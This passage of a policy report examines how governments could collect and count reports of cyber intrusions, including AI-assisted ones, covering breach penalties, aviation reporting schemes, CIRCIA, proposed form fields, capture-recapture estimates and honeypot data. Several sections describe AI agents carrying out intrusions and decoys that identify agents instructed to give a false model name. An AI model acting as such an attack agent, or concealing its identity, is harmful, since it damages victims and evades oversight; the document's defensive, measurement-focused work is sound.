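| Penalty | Amount | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum South Korean fine for KT's late report | About $21,000 | 99.6% |
| Booking.com, for telling the Dutch regulator 22 days late (2021) | €475,000 | About 90% |
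| Unisys, for misleading investors (2024) | $4 million | 56% |
| Uber's settlement with the US states over its hidden breach (2018) | $148 million | 3% |

The actual cost of reporting differed between these companies, and some of the penalties also covered other failings. The calculation still overstates the threat of fines, because it assumes that regulators fine every company they catch. If they fined only one in ten, a $4 million fine would average $400,000 per company caught, and the chance of discovery would have to be 93 percent for hiding an intrusion to cost as much as reporting it.

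The legal maximum is often much higher than the fines regulators impose. Under the GDPR, a company that fails to report a breach can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €5 billion is €100 million, which would be enough in most of the invented cases above.

Penalties for failing to report properly can be rare. In Australia, a court ordered the first civil penalties under the Privacy Act in October 2025, more than seven years after the duty to report breaches began. Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, had to pay A$5.8 million, including A$800,000 for notifying the regulator too late. The regulator had already received thousands of notifications by then, so past fines evidently weren't what led most of those organizations to report. They may have feared being the first to be fined, wanted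 to obey the law, or expected the breach to become public.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting safety incidents in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports the following year. A pilot who sends NASA a report within ten days gets back a dated receipt. The FAA can still investigate if it learns of the violation some other way, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was unintentional and the pilot had not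 committed another in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and it does not stop an employer from disciplining the pilot or an injured passenger from suing.

A few minutes of paperwork removes most of F from the calculation, which makes filing a report worthwhile for a pilot whose mistake may already be on a radar recording.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 7,000 a month by the late 2010s. Air traffic also grew, online forms made filing easier, and airlines began to pass on reports from their own programmes, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase the protection caused.

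In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers, but also confidential and free of punishment for honest mistakes. Failing to report remained an offence. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Most were presumably minor. Because the law introduced the duty and the protection together, their separate effects are unknown. But the increase was about ten times as large as the one that followed when Canada made breach reporting compulsory without comparable protection.

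EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied to aviation since November 2015, also combines compulsory reporting with protection for people who report. Pilots, engineers and controllers must report listed events within 72 hours, and their employers then have another 72 hours to pass the reports on. Employers may not punish staff because of a report. Authorities generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only from a report, though national criminal law still applies. People lose the protection if they broke the rules deliberately or disregarded an obvious and serious risk. The EU already had compulsory reporting under a 2003 directive, so comparing report numbers before and after 2015 would not isolate the effect of the new protections.

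### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike natural hazards, intruders can read published lessons and change their methods, and they can attack the reporting system itself. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts about reporting attacks on AI agents, and some of them warned that reports could leak or that attackers could target the system that collects them. CISA faces this risk. In January 2024 intruders got into one of its tools, which held security assessments of chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that they had copied any data.

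Intrusions also leave more victims who may sue than pilot errors do. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and corrects the mistake usually harms nobody, but a retailer that loses customer records may face a class action even if the regulator has promised not to penalize it. In this respect, the analogy with aviation works better for near misses, which leave nobody with much of a claim.

Pilots report their own mistakes, but in most cybersecurity schemes the organization reports, and an employee who knows more may be under orders to keep quiet. The EU's ban on punishing staff for aviation reports addresses that problem more directly than confidentiality for the company would. A similar rule for intrusions would let a security engineer report to an agency without the employer's permission.

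Waiving a penalty is also worth less when discovery is unlikely. If a quiet intrusion has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, a promise to waive a $1 million fine is worth $50,000 to the victim, which would barely cover the legal fees for writing the report.

### What CIRCIA protects

According to Poireault, CIRCIA shields reports from release under the Freedom of Information Act and from use as evidence in enforcement actions, unless the organization gives up these protections. The Act also bars lawsuits based on the report itself and keeps the report and any drafts out of evidence in court.

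The protection does not cover the underlying intrusion. Customers can still sue over stolen data, and a regulator that learns the facts elsewhere can still act on them. There is also an exception that lets a regulator use the contents of a CISA report if it accepts that report in place of its own form. The single report that industry wants could therefore leave companies with less protection.

The value of CIRCIA's confidentiality therefore depends on what else the victim has to disclose. A hospital that loses patient records must notify the patients anyway, so a confidential CISA report saves it little. A manufacturer that loses only its designs may not have to tell anyone else. If a confidential report costs the manufacturer $200,000 in staff time and legal advice, and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, a penalty above $3.8 million makes reporting less expensive than staying silent.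 If it had to announce the theft publicly at a cost of $5 million, the penalty would have to exceed $95 million.

The Act sets no fine for failing to report. CISA can request the information, issue a subpoena and then refer the case to the Justice Department, which can go to court. Emil Sayegh of the security company CyberSheath told Poireault that this will make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority". That may well be true for defense contractors, because the government can suspend or bar organizations from federal contracts if they don't comply. A private water company has less to fear, but Frank Balonis of Kiteworks pointed out that if it answers only after a subpoena, it loses the protection for what it hands over.

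None of this applies until the final rule takes effect, but the protections are in the Act itself, so CISA cannot remove them by rule.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA), limits companies' liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a threat with the government or each other. A company can share an attacker's internet address, as firms did during the South Korean bank attacks, without describing its own failures, so sharing is much less burdensome than filing a full incident report.

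Congress let the cybersecurity information-sharing law expire in September 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. The law has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Three dozen business groups want Congress to renew the law for ten years and cite AI threats as a reason (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026).

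Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will accept a long renewal of the law only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. That dispute has little to do with cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a renewal until 2035, but the full House had not voted on it by October.

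The uncertainty over renewal is a small test of whether liability protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though its absence may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. His members had already joined a group that shares such information, so they were the least likely to stop. Many companies may also have expected Congress to restore the protection, and one Senate bill would have covered the first lapse retroactively. The episode suggests that organizations already sharing information can continue through a gap in protection, but it is little evidence of how a gap affects a company that has never shared anything and whose lawyers are looking for a reason to refuse.

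Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that would give Congress time to update the definitions for AI. One of his examples is distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He thinks the existing wording already covers much of what companies need to share about AI.

### Does immunity shield negligence?

The main objection to these protections is that a company with very poor security could escape the consequences by filing a report. The people whose data it lost would bear the harm, and other companies would have less reason to spend money on security.

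Supporters of these protections can reply that a law can protect the report without protecting the conduct. Under CIRCIA, a customer can still sue over an unpatched server and demand the company's own records of it. The customer cannot use the company's report to CISA in the lawsuit, but without the protection the company might not have filed one. This reply is convincing for laws that keep reports confidential or limit their use as evidence, but it fails for a law that cancels the customer's claim altogether. Neither CIRCIA nor the aviation schemes do that.

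A compromise is to reduce the consequences, without removing them, for organizations that had taken measures such as encrypting their data. In a Canadian committee hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, a member of parliament raised the worry that an institution might cover up a breach for fear of penalties, and recalled that a witness had suggested this approach. A related Ohio law has, since 2018, given companies that follow a recognised security standard a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

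However, rewarding good security in this way could distort a count of intrusions. Suppose reporting costs a careful company $2 million, after the reduction, and a careless one $8 million. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the penalty for not reporting must exceed $8 million to make reporting the less expensive choice for the careful company, and $32 million for the careless one. A penalty of $20 million would therefore bring in reports only from careful companies, and the count would miss the companies that are easiest to break into, including for fairly unskilled attackers using AI agents. Reducing penalties for any company that reports promptly, whatever its security, would give careless companies a reason to report too, but it would do less to reward companies that had protected their data.

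## What a reporting system would have to collect

Even if every victim organization reported its intrusions, analysts would learn only what victims were asked and could answer. The purpose of a report should therefore determine its questions, as Healey argues. In 2022, before CIRCIA's draft existed, a group of security companies and associations also urged CISA, in *Framework for Cyber Incident Reporting*, to identify the purposes of its reporting requirement, since one report can serve several.

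### Three purposes

| Purpose | Useful deadline | What the agency needs | Does AI use matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the victim | Immediately | Whom to call, which systems are down, whether the attacker is still inside | Rarely |
| Warn other targets | Hours or days | The way in, the attacker's internet addresses, fingerprints of malicious files | Sometimes, because agents can attack many organizations quickly |
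| Track what AI lets attackers do | Months | What the AI did, how anyone knows, how much a person directed it, whether it worked | Always |

CISA cited the first two purposes when it launched its reporting portal. It can serve both without knowing whether the attacker used AI, which is probably why it has not asked.

A reporting system would have to collect evidence of whether unskilled people are succeeding at attacks that used to be beyond them, and which models they are using. A government may need this information to decide whether to restrict a model's hacking abilities, and a developer may need it to decide whether to offer those abilities only to vetted security staff. A count of "AI incidents" alone would not help much with either decision. Restricting a commercial model will achieve less if attackers do just as well with open-weight models.

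### What existing forms ask about AI

| Form or vocabulary | AI field? | Where AI use could go |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's voluntary form | No question about it | Free text, or an ATT&CK technique |
| FBI complaints | Not among the crime types | The complainant's own description |
| GDPR breach notification | No | Description of the breach |
| NIS2 final report | No | Type of threat or root cause |
| DORA template for financial firms | No | "Other" techniques |
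| EU code of practice for AI developers | Yes | The model involved and the evidence of its role |
| VERIS | Not in its basic scheme | Notes or custom fields |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Partly | An entry for obtaining AI tools |

CISA released its revised form on 9 November 2026. The draft it had filed with the White House budget office, *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, requires an organization to choose among malware, error, hacking, social engineering, insider misuse and "other". The organization must also select the techniques it observed or tick a box saying it has none to report yet. Naming the attacker is optional. The draft has no question about whether the attacker used AI, and Mascellino does not mention one among the changes in the released version.

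The incident types closely match those in VERIS, the vocabulary behind Verizon's annual report on data breaches. VERIS describes an incident by who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how. AI does not fit neatly into any of these categories because it is a means of carrying out many different actions.

ATT&CK is slightly better. It lists obtaining artificial intelligence tools among the techniques attackers use to prepare. A victim could select that entry on CISA's form, but it would record only that the attacker had obtained such a tool, not whether they used a chatbot to polish an email or let an agent run the whole intrusion.

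Getting CISA to add a question may be hard, even though it has accepted suggestions before. CISA received only three comments on an earlier version of the form in late 2024, and it agreed to add questions about how well prepared the victim had been and about internet address logs. Neither question is in the later set for voluntary reports, which CISA had shortened to reduce the burden. CISA would have to make room in that shorter set for a question about AI.

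#### The FBI's count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that "contained references to" AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. These figures appeared in the first section on AI in the 25-year history of the FBI's annual report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The center has no crime type for AI, as it does for ransomware and investment fraud.

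The figure is mostly about fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams involving AI accounted for $632 million in losses, about 70 percent of the AI total. The FBI thinks the figures may be too low, because victims do not always realise that a scammer used AI. Some could also be too high, because someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading robot" would naturally mention AI in a complaint even if the scammer never used it.

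#### European forms

EU reporting rules for victims have a similar gap. NIS2 requires a final report to cover the likely threat or root cause, and the DORA template lets a bank select techniques such as phishing or ransomware, but neither provides a place to report the attacker's use of AI.

The EU asks AI developers for much more. Under the AI Act's code of practice, a developer's report on a serious incident should identify the model, the chain of events and the evidence that the model was involved. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the most detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. But these reports go to the AI Office, while victims report to national authorities. An official who wanted both accounts of an intrusion would have to find the two reports and recognise that they described the same event.

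### A minimum record

Seven fields would cover most of what is needed to track the danger from AI.

| Field | Why it matters | Who can usually fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Separates a well-written lure from an agent that ran the attack | Developer, or an investigator with the attacker's files |
| Evidence and confidence | Lets analysts set weak cases aside | Whoever says that AI was used |
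| Model, if known | Shows whether restricting one model would help | Developer or investigator |
| Human involvement | Shows how much skill and labour an attack still takes | Developer or investigator |
| Time from entry to goal | Shows how long defenders have to react | Victim |
| Harm | Separates nuisances from disasters | Victim |
| Outcome, including failure | Shows how often AI-assisted attacks work | Victim, security firm or developer |

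The victim can fill in only about half of them without help. A form that made the other half compulsory would collect guesses.

The confidence field could be simple. Sidhu and colleagues describe a system for classifying AI failures in which each label is either "known" or "potential". For intrusions, three levels would be better: "confirmed" for a prompt log that matches the victim's records, "probable" for traces of a known AI tool, and "possible" for timing or style alone. The field's other two answers would be "found none" and "did not look".

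Human involvement is harder to record. A percentage like Anthropic's estimate for the Claude Code campaign depends on whether one counts commands, hours or decisions. A person who picks thirty targets and approves each theft types very little but still makes the most important decisions. A report would be more informative if it listed the decisions a person made, such as choosing the target and approving the break-in and the theft.

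For attacks on AI agents, Pustozerova and colleagues would collect much more, including the agent's memory, permissions and tools, its messages to other agents and a trace of its actions. They think the same information could also describe incidents that an agent causes. That would suit a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had the records. When a criminal runs the agent, usually only the developer or someone who has obtained the attacker's files could supply these details, so the details belong in an optional attachment.

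Records may also be deleted before investigators ask for them. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a compromise that develops slowly. That rule covers AI systems the Act regulates, not attackers' chats, but the same problem would arise if a victim discovered an intrusion after seven months and the developer had already deleted the prompts. An agency that receives a report with signs of AI use should therefore immediately ask the developers whose models were likely used to preserve their records, even if nobody will study them for months.

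### One intrusion, recorded twice

In a hypothetical case, a company that makes industrial valves finds a strange program on a file server on Tuesday morning. It files a report with an agency on Friday, close to 72 hours later. The agency passes the attacker's internet addresses to AI developers, and one of them finds a matching account. Meanwhile, an outside investigator gets into a server the attacker left open.

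| Field | Friday's report | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Unknown | An agent searched the network, chose the files and copied them |
| Evidence and confidence | Failed commands corrected within seconds; possible | Developer's log matches 212 commands in the company's logs; confirmed |
| Model | Unknown | A commercial model ran the commands, an open-weight one sorted the files |
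| Human involvement | Unknown | A person bought a password, chose the company and approved the copying |
| Time from entry to goal | 6 hours | 9 days, with the agent active for 4 hours |
| Harm | 40 gigabytes copied, contents unknown | Designs for three products, no personal data |
| Outcome | Data copied | Data copied, but an attempt to delete the backups failed |

On Friday, the company had found the attacker's second login but not the first, so the intrusion looked much faster than it was. The company did nothing wrong, but an analyst who measured the speed of attacks from first reports alone would overestimate how much AI had sped up attackers.

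The agency should keep both versions, with their dates. If it overwrote Friday's report, nobody could later check whether victims were getting better at recognising AI use in the first three days. It should also ask for the second version, because otherwise the case would stay "possible". That would happen often, since CISA assumes that only half of those who report will send an update, and a quarter will send a second one.

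A short follow-up question after 90 days would help. If each of the 26,000 respondents CISA expects in a year spent ten minutes answering it, the total would be about 4,300 hours, roughly 2 percent of the time CISA already expects them to spend on reports.

Someone also has to match reports that describe the same intrusion. The valve company, the developer and the investigator might each file one, and a careless count would show three intrusions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody in AI incident governance has settled when one incident ends and another begins, or whether repeated failures count once or many times. The agency could give each victim's case an ID and each campaign another. The attacks on South Korean banks that match the session records CrowdStrike found would then be recorded as one campaign with many victims, and analysts could count campaigns or victims, depending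 on their question.

### One form or many

Reporting is already a considerable burden. Healey cites a US government count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting incidents to federal agencies. *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors complained about conflicting and redundant rules.

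Estimates of how long a report takes differ a lot. Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, gives CISA's estimate for the new form as 30 minutes, including gathering information. But the supporting paper CISA filed for the form allows three hours for a first report and seven and a half for each update. In tests, people took 45 to 90 minutes just to complete an earlier version. The new form is shorter, but half an hour still seems optimistic for a company in the middle of an intrusion.

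Even CISA's larger estimate, 198,250 hours a year, is too low by its own figures. It includes 52,000 hours for first reports, but 26,000 reports at three hours each come to 78,000 hours, so the total should be 224,250.

The number of questions matters because most reports to CISA are voluntary. A shorter, easier form will lead more organizations to report without being required to, according to the *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2022), a proposal by the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Institute for Security and Technology. The framework's 2023 version, for use in any country, sorts the questions into three layers. Everyone would answer the first, the second would depend on the type of incident, and the third, which covers technical detail, would be optional for most.

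Questions about AI use would fit this structure well. The first layer would need only one: did investigators find signs that the attacker used AI? Only organizations that answered yes would see the rest. CISA's form already works similarly, since each organization sees only the questions that apply to it.

A question on that form would also reach organizations that use it to satisfy certain rules for power grids, nuclear plants, pipelines, railways, airports and ports. CISA intends to forward reports to other regulators that have agreed to this. However, CISA will use a different form for CIRCIA, so it would have to put the same question on both to keep the numbers comparable.

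Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that merging the rules has become less important because AI can do much of the compliance work. This is a fair point about copying the same facts into thirteen forms, but software cannot supply a fact that nobody has investigated. A program that fills in every box might give a confident answer about AI use without any evidence. If companies automate their reports, it becomes more important to ask what evidence supports each answer.

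### Compulsory, voluntary or both

The minimum record would best come from a mixture of sources. Victims of serious intrusions could have a duty to report the facts they hold, such as the time of entry and the harm, and to say whether the intruder used AI, with "don't know" as an allowed answer. Developers and security firms would supply most of the rest.

CISA's current form accepts reports from third parties, such as law firms and incident response firms, only if the victim has expressly authorised them to report. An AI developer that sees a banned user attack a retailer has no such authorisation, and the retailer may not know about the attack. Developers need a separate channel that lets them name the target confidentially.

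People inside a company should be able to contribute too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Most of those incidents were service failures rather than attacks, but a system that accepted only automated alerts would probably miss many intrusions too.

### Counting attacks that failed

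Without reports of failed attacks, analysts cannot tell whether attackers are getting better or just trying more often. Suppose that AI agents attack 200 organizations one year and get into 10, then attack 1,000 the next year and get into 20. Successful intrusions have doubled, but the success rate has fallen from 5 to 2 percent. If the agents had attacked only 200 organizations in the second year and still got into 20, their success rate would have risen from 5 to 10 percent, and a government would respond differently.

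According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted system collects reports of near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect theirs. The EU's and the OECD's definitions of an AI incident both require actual harm. Volume is one practical difficulty, since a large company's firewall may block thousands of crude probes a day. A system could reasonably limit reports to cases where the attacker got past at least one defence, or where the evidence of AI use was at least "probable".

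Few organizations will study an attack they have blocked, but three other groups can. Security firms see failed attacks across many customers, some researchers run decoy systems to attract attackers, and AI developers can see attempts that the target never noticed. A voluntary scheme aimed at these three groups would collect more useful near misses than requiring every company to report, though any attack success rate calculated from the reports would cover only the attacks these groups saw.

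### Avoiding false precision

A yes-or-no question about AI would produce a tidy percentage that meant very little. Suppose an agency receives 400 reports of intrusions with these answers:

| Answer | Reports |
|---|---|
| AI use confirmed | 30 |
| AI use probable | 50 |
| AI use possible | 90 |
| Looked and found no signs | 150 |
| Did not look | 80 |

Investigators looked for AI in 320 of the 400 cases. They confirmed it in 9 percent of those and at least suspected it in 53 percent. The true share could be higher than 53 percent, because AI use may leave no signs. The agency should publish the whole table, since either figure alone would mislead people. Anyone who wants a trend can follow the confirmed cases and check whether more investigators have started looking for AI.

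Public health agencies have long worked with numbers like these. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a raw count of AI incidents combines how often a given amount of use leads to harm, how much people use the technology, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. They propose that expert panels judge which of six phases a type of harm is in, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". Each phase would call for a different response.

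Abraham and colleagues tried this on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, which provides reliable data for comparison. A public database built mainly from news stories had 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57 percent of months. Statistical models could not determine the risk from such data. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts can still make a useful judgment if they combine the data with what they know of the field.

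A panel could apply the same method to AI-assisted intrusions, but it would need some measure of how many attackers use AI, because "rapid expansion" means that incidents grow faster than use of the technology. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight open-source projects on GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. Censys's count of exposed ARTEX copies could serve the same purpose for intrusions, though it too would measure use only indirectly.

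A record needs both the date of the event and the date of the report. In the self-driving data, reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event, so counts for the most recent six months would nearly always be too low.

Expert judgments also carry risks, such as being repeated as research findings. Abraham and colleagues report that a blog post by the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and that four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A panel on AI-assisted intrusions should publish its reasons and disagreements along with its verdict.

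### Publishing figures without naming victims

The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* points out that cybersecurity has no equivalent of the official figures for inflation or unemployment. In 2020 a commission set up by Congress recommended a federal bureau of cyber statistics to produce them. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* notes that even good data often disappear when the web pages that hold them go offline.

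CISA's voluntary form will not fill this gap, because CISA states that the results "will not be published for statistical purposes". CIRCIA is more promising because it requires CISA to publish anonymised findings from the reports every quarter, though CISA could meet that requirement with general observations and few numbers.

Removing a victim's name is often not enough to hide its identity. If an agency reported that an AI agent had shut down one water company in Vermont in March, local people would know which one. Statistical offices usually withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, five cases. They also have to check that readers can't work out the withheld figure by subtraction. If the agency published a national total of 12 water companies and a total of 11 outside Vermont, readers could tell that the twelfth was in Vermont.

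This protection makes AI harder to track, because a minimum of five would hide the first few cases of a new kind of attack, which are the most interesting. The agency could combine sectors or quarters until the number is large enough. It could also publish a technical description without the victim's industry, location or exact date, since what the agent did matters more for most safety purposes than which state it happened in.

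An expert warned in Security Magazine's *Security experts discuss CISA's cyber incident reporting portal* that the full records would also be "a big target" for attackers. CISA receives fewer than ten reports a year that qualify for the strongest legal protection available for voluntary reports, so companies do not seem to rely on it much.

An agency that removed names immediately, as NASA does, could no longer match a victim's report to a developer's. It could instead store names separately under a case number and delete the link once the developer and investigator had added their parts. In the valve company's case, that would have taken at least ten weeks. A thief who copied the records after that would learn how the attack worked but would have to guess whom it had hit. The guess might be easy if only one company made that kind of valve, so the agency should also delete free-text descriptions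 and product names from the long-term record.

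## Estimating the intrusions that nobody reports

Even a perfect reporting form cannot show how many victims never filled it in. If an agency receives 320 reports of AI-assisted intrusions in a year, the true number could be 400 or 4,000. The unreported share also changes over time. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) summarises research which found that recorded data breaches in the United States grew substantially after states began to pass notification laws. A rising count of AI-assisted intrusions could likewise mean that victims and investigators had become better at spotting them.

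Some researchers decline to estimate the total. Lemieux and Abouzeid analysed 18 incidents involving agents under training or test, but say they cannot show how often such incidents happen because they could study only disclosed ones. A 2025 report from the US National Academies, quoted in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026), concluded that "an exact enumeration of cybercrime from any single data resource is infeasible". Combining two or more sources can give a better estimate.

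### Two lists and their overlap

Capture-recapture began as a way to count animals. Biologists catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch another batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software.

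Suppose a regulator has a list of 200 AI-assisted intrusions from one year, and an AI developer has found 150 in its account logs. Someone compares the lists and finds 30 intrusions on both. The regulator therefore knows about 30 of the developer's 150, or 20 percent. If it knows about the same share of all AI-assisted intrusions, its 200 cases are 20 percent of the total, which must be 1,000:

total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

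The two lists together contain 320 different intrusions (200 + 150 − 30), which leaves 680 of the estimated 1,000 on neither list. Chance alone could easily put the estimated total anywhere between about 700 and 1,300.

The overlap can also show whether a rising count comes from more intrusions or better detection. In both versions of the second year below, each list doubles in length.

| | Regulator | Developer | On both | Seen in total | Estimate |
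|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 150 | 30 | 320 | 1,000 |
| Second year, if intrusions double | 400 | 300 | 60 | 640 | 2,000 |
| Second year, if only detection improves | 400 | 300 | 120 | 580 | 1,000 |

The number of intrusions seen increases greatly in both versions, but we can distinguish them by the overlap between the two sources. If each source finds twice as large a share of the same intrusions, the two will find many more of them in common.

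### When the estimate goes wrong

The formula assumes that an intrusion on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. A regulator and a developer that alert each other to intrusions will break this assumption. Suppose the first year's lists had stayed the same length, but alerts had raised the overlap from 30 to 60. The estimate would fall from 1,000 to 200 × 150 ÷ 60, or 500, even though the number of intrusions had not changed. To avoid this, each source should record how it first learned of a case. An intrusion that the regulator knows about only because the developer reported it should count only on the developer's list.

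The two sources may also cover different kinds of intrusion. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 intrusions with commercial models and another 1,000 with open-weight models, whose use no developer can observe. The regulator learns of 200 of the first kind but only 50 of the second, because no developer can confirm that the attacker used AI. If the developer's list still contains 150 intrusions and 30 still appear on both lists, the estimate is 250 × 150 ÷ 30, or 1,250, when the true number is 2,000.

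Wrong labels have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If 50 of the regulator's original 200 cases did not involve AI, they would match nothing on the developer's list, and the estimate would be 1,000 instead of 750. Missed matches also push the estimate up. If clerks failed to recognise 5 of the 30 shared cases, the estimate would rise to 1,200.

Matching the two lists is hard because a regulator may record a company's legal name while the developer knows only the web address that its user attacked. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) describes combining several sets of incident data by comparing company names, industry codes and addresses. A shared case number would be more reliable. Both lists must also cover intrusions that occurred in the same period and use the same definition of an AI-assisted intrusion.

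### Ransomware in the Netherlands

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. It used three lists: police reports, cases from the country's leading incident response firm, and Dutch victims named on ransomware gangs' websites. Matching entries by company name, size and date left 477 distinct attacks.

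| Company size | On at least one list | On two or more | Estimated unseen (95% interval) | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (251 or more employees) | 57 | 19 | 81 (55 to 123) | 41% |
| Medium (51 to 250) | 88 | 27 | 131 (98 to 190) | 40% |
| Small (up to 50) | 332 | 12 | 2,373 (1,273 to 7,057) | 12% |

The 41 and 40 percent are the shares of attacks that appeared on at least one of the three lists, although the paper's abstract describes them as the shares reported to the police. The police knew of about 35 percent of the attacks on large companies and 34 percent of those on medium ones.

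The estimate for small companies is almost useless, as the researchers say. Only 12 of the 332 known attacks appeared on more than one list, and the estimated number of unseen attacks ranged from 751 to 11,978 depending on the statistical model.

Some of the lists in the Dutch data are not independent. The police knew about 10 of the 11 large companies on the response firm's list, but only 10 of the 19 on the gangs' websites. Perhaps the response firm encouraged its clients to go to the police. Applied to the police's 48 cases and the firm's 11, the simple formula gives about 53 attacks on large companies, fewer than the 57 already known. The police and website lists give 91. With a third list, statisticians can measure the dependence between lists and allow for it, which is how Meurs and colleagues arrived at their estimate of 138.

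The researchers consider their results close to those of a Dutch government survey of businesses, but the differences seem large. The survey implies that 3.2 percent of large companies suffered a ransomware attack each year, while the researchers estimate 1.3 percent. For medium companies, the figures are 1.9 and 0.6 percent. The researchers suggest that some respondents may have counted failed attacks or attacks on their suppliers. If respondents did not do this, the method missed more than half of the attacks, even with three lists.

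### Sources that do not need the victim's consent

#### Internet scans

*ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Censys found 1,465 computers running exposed copies of the attack tool ARTEX. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which left about 815 deployments that looked distinct. Among all 1,465 computers, 155 also ran at least one other tool that Censys classes as a threat, and 32 had open folders containing attack tools. Silas Cutler, who did the research for Censys, said that authorised testers run many of the copies.

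Counting running tools does not give a count of intrusions, because one operator might use a tool to break into dozens of organizations while another never gets it to work.

Counts from different scanners are not comparable either. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 30 November that Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet, had found about 4,200 exposed instances. That is nearly three times Censys's figure from 25 days earlier, but Censys counted only ARTEX, while Shadowserver counted a wider range of AI hacking tools.

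#### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy server that does no real work, so almost anyone who tries to break into it is an attacker or a researcher. Honeypots produced data within hours when two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, became public on 21 October 2026.

The counts varied widely between monitoring networks. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reported attempts from nine internet addresses in 48 hours. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), which used sensors protecting real servers at 771 organizations, reported 1,187 addresses in five days. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reported 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses by 28 October. OffSeq had a small set of decoys, so the size of each network probably explains much of the difference.

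Very few of the attempts worked. GreyNoise confirmed two successful attacks, both from the same address, on decoys it had deliberately left vulnerable. OffSeq's decoys could not have recorded a success, because nobody can break into them. The security firm Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Real intrusions followed, and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls. The number of attempts is therefore a very poor guide to the number of intrusions.

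Decoys are better at showing trends. A company that runs the same decoys in the same way all year can compare attacks per decoy from month to month. But the counts above do not separate AI agents from ordinary scripts.

A newer kind of decoy might identify which AI model an intruder is using. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that offer an intruder something valuable, such as passwords, but require information first. One requires an AI agent to name its model and write a short text with each request. If the agent does not give a believable name, a program compares its writing with samples from known models. In tests with 15 models, this method identified the right one about 90 percent of the time. Writing style still helped to identify agents that were told to give a false name.

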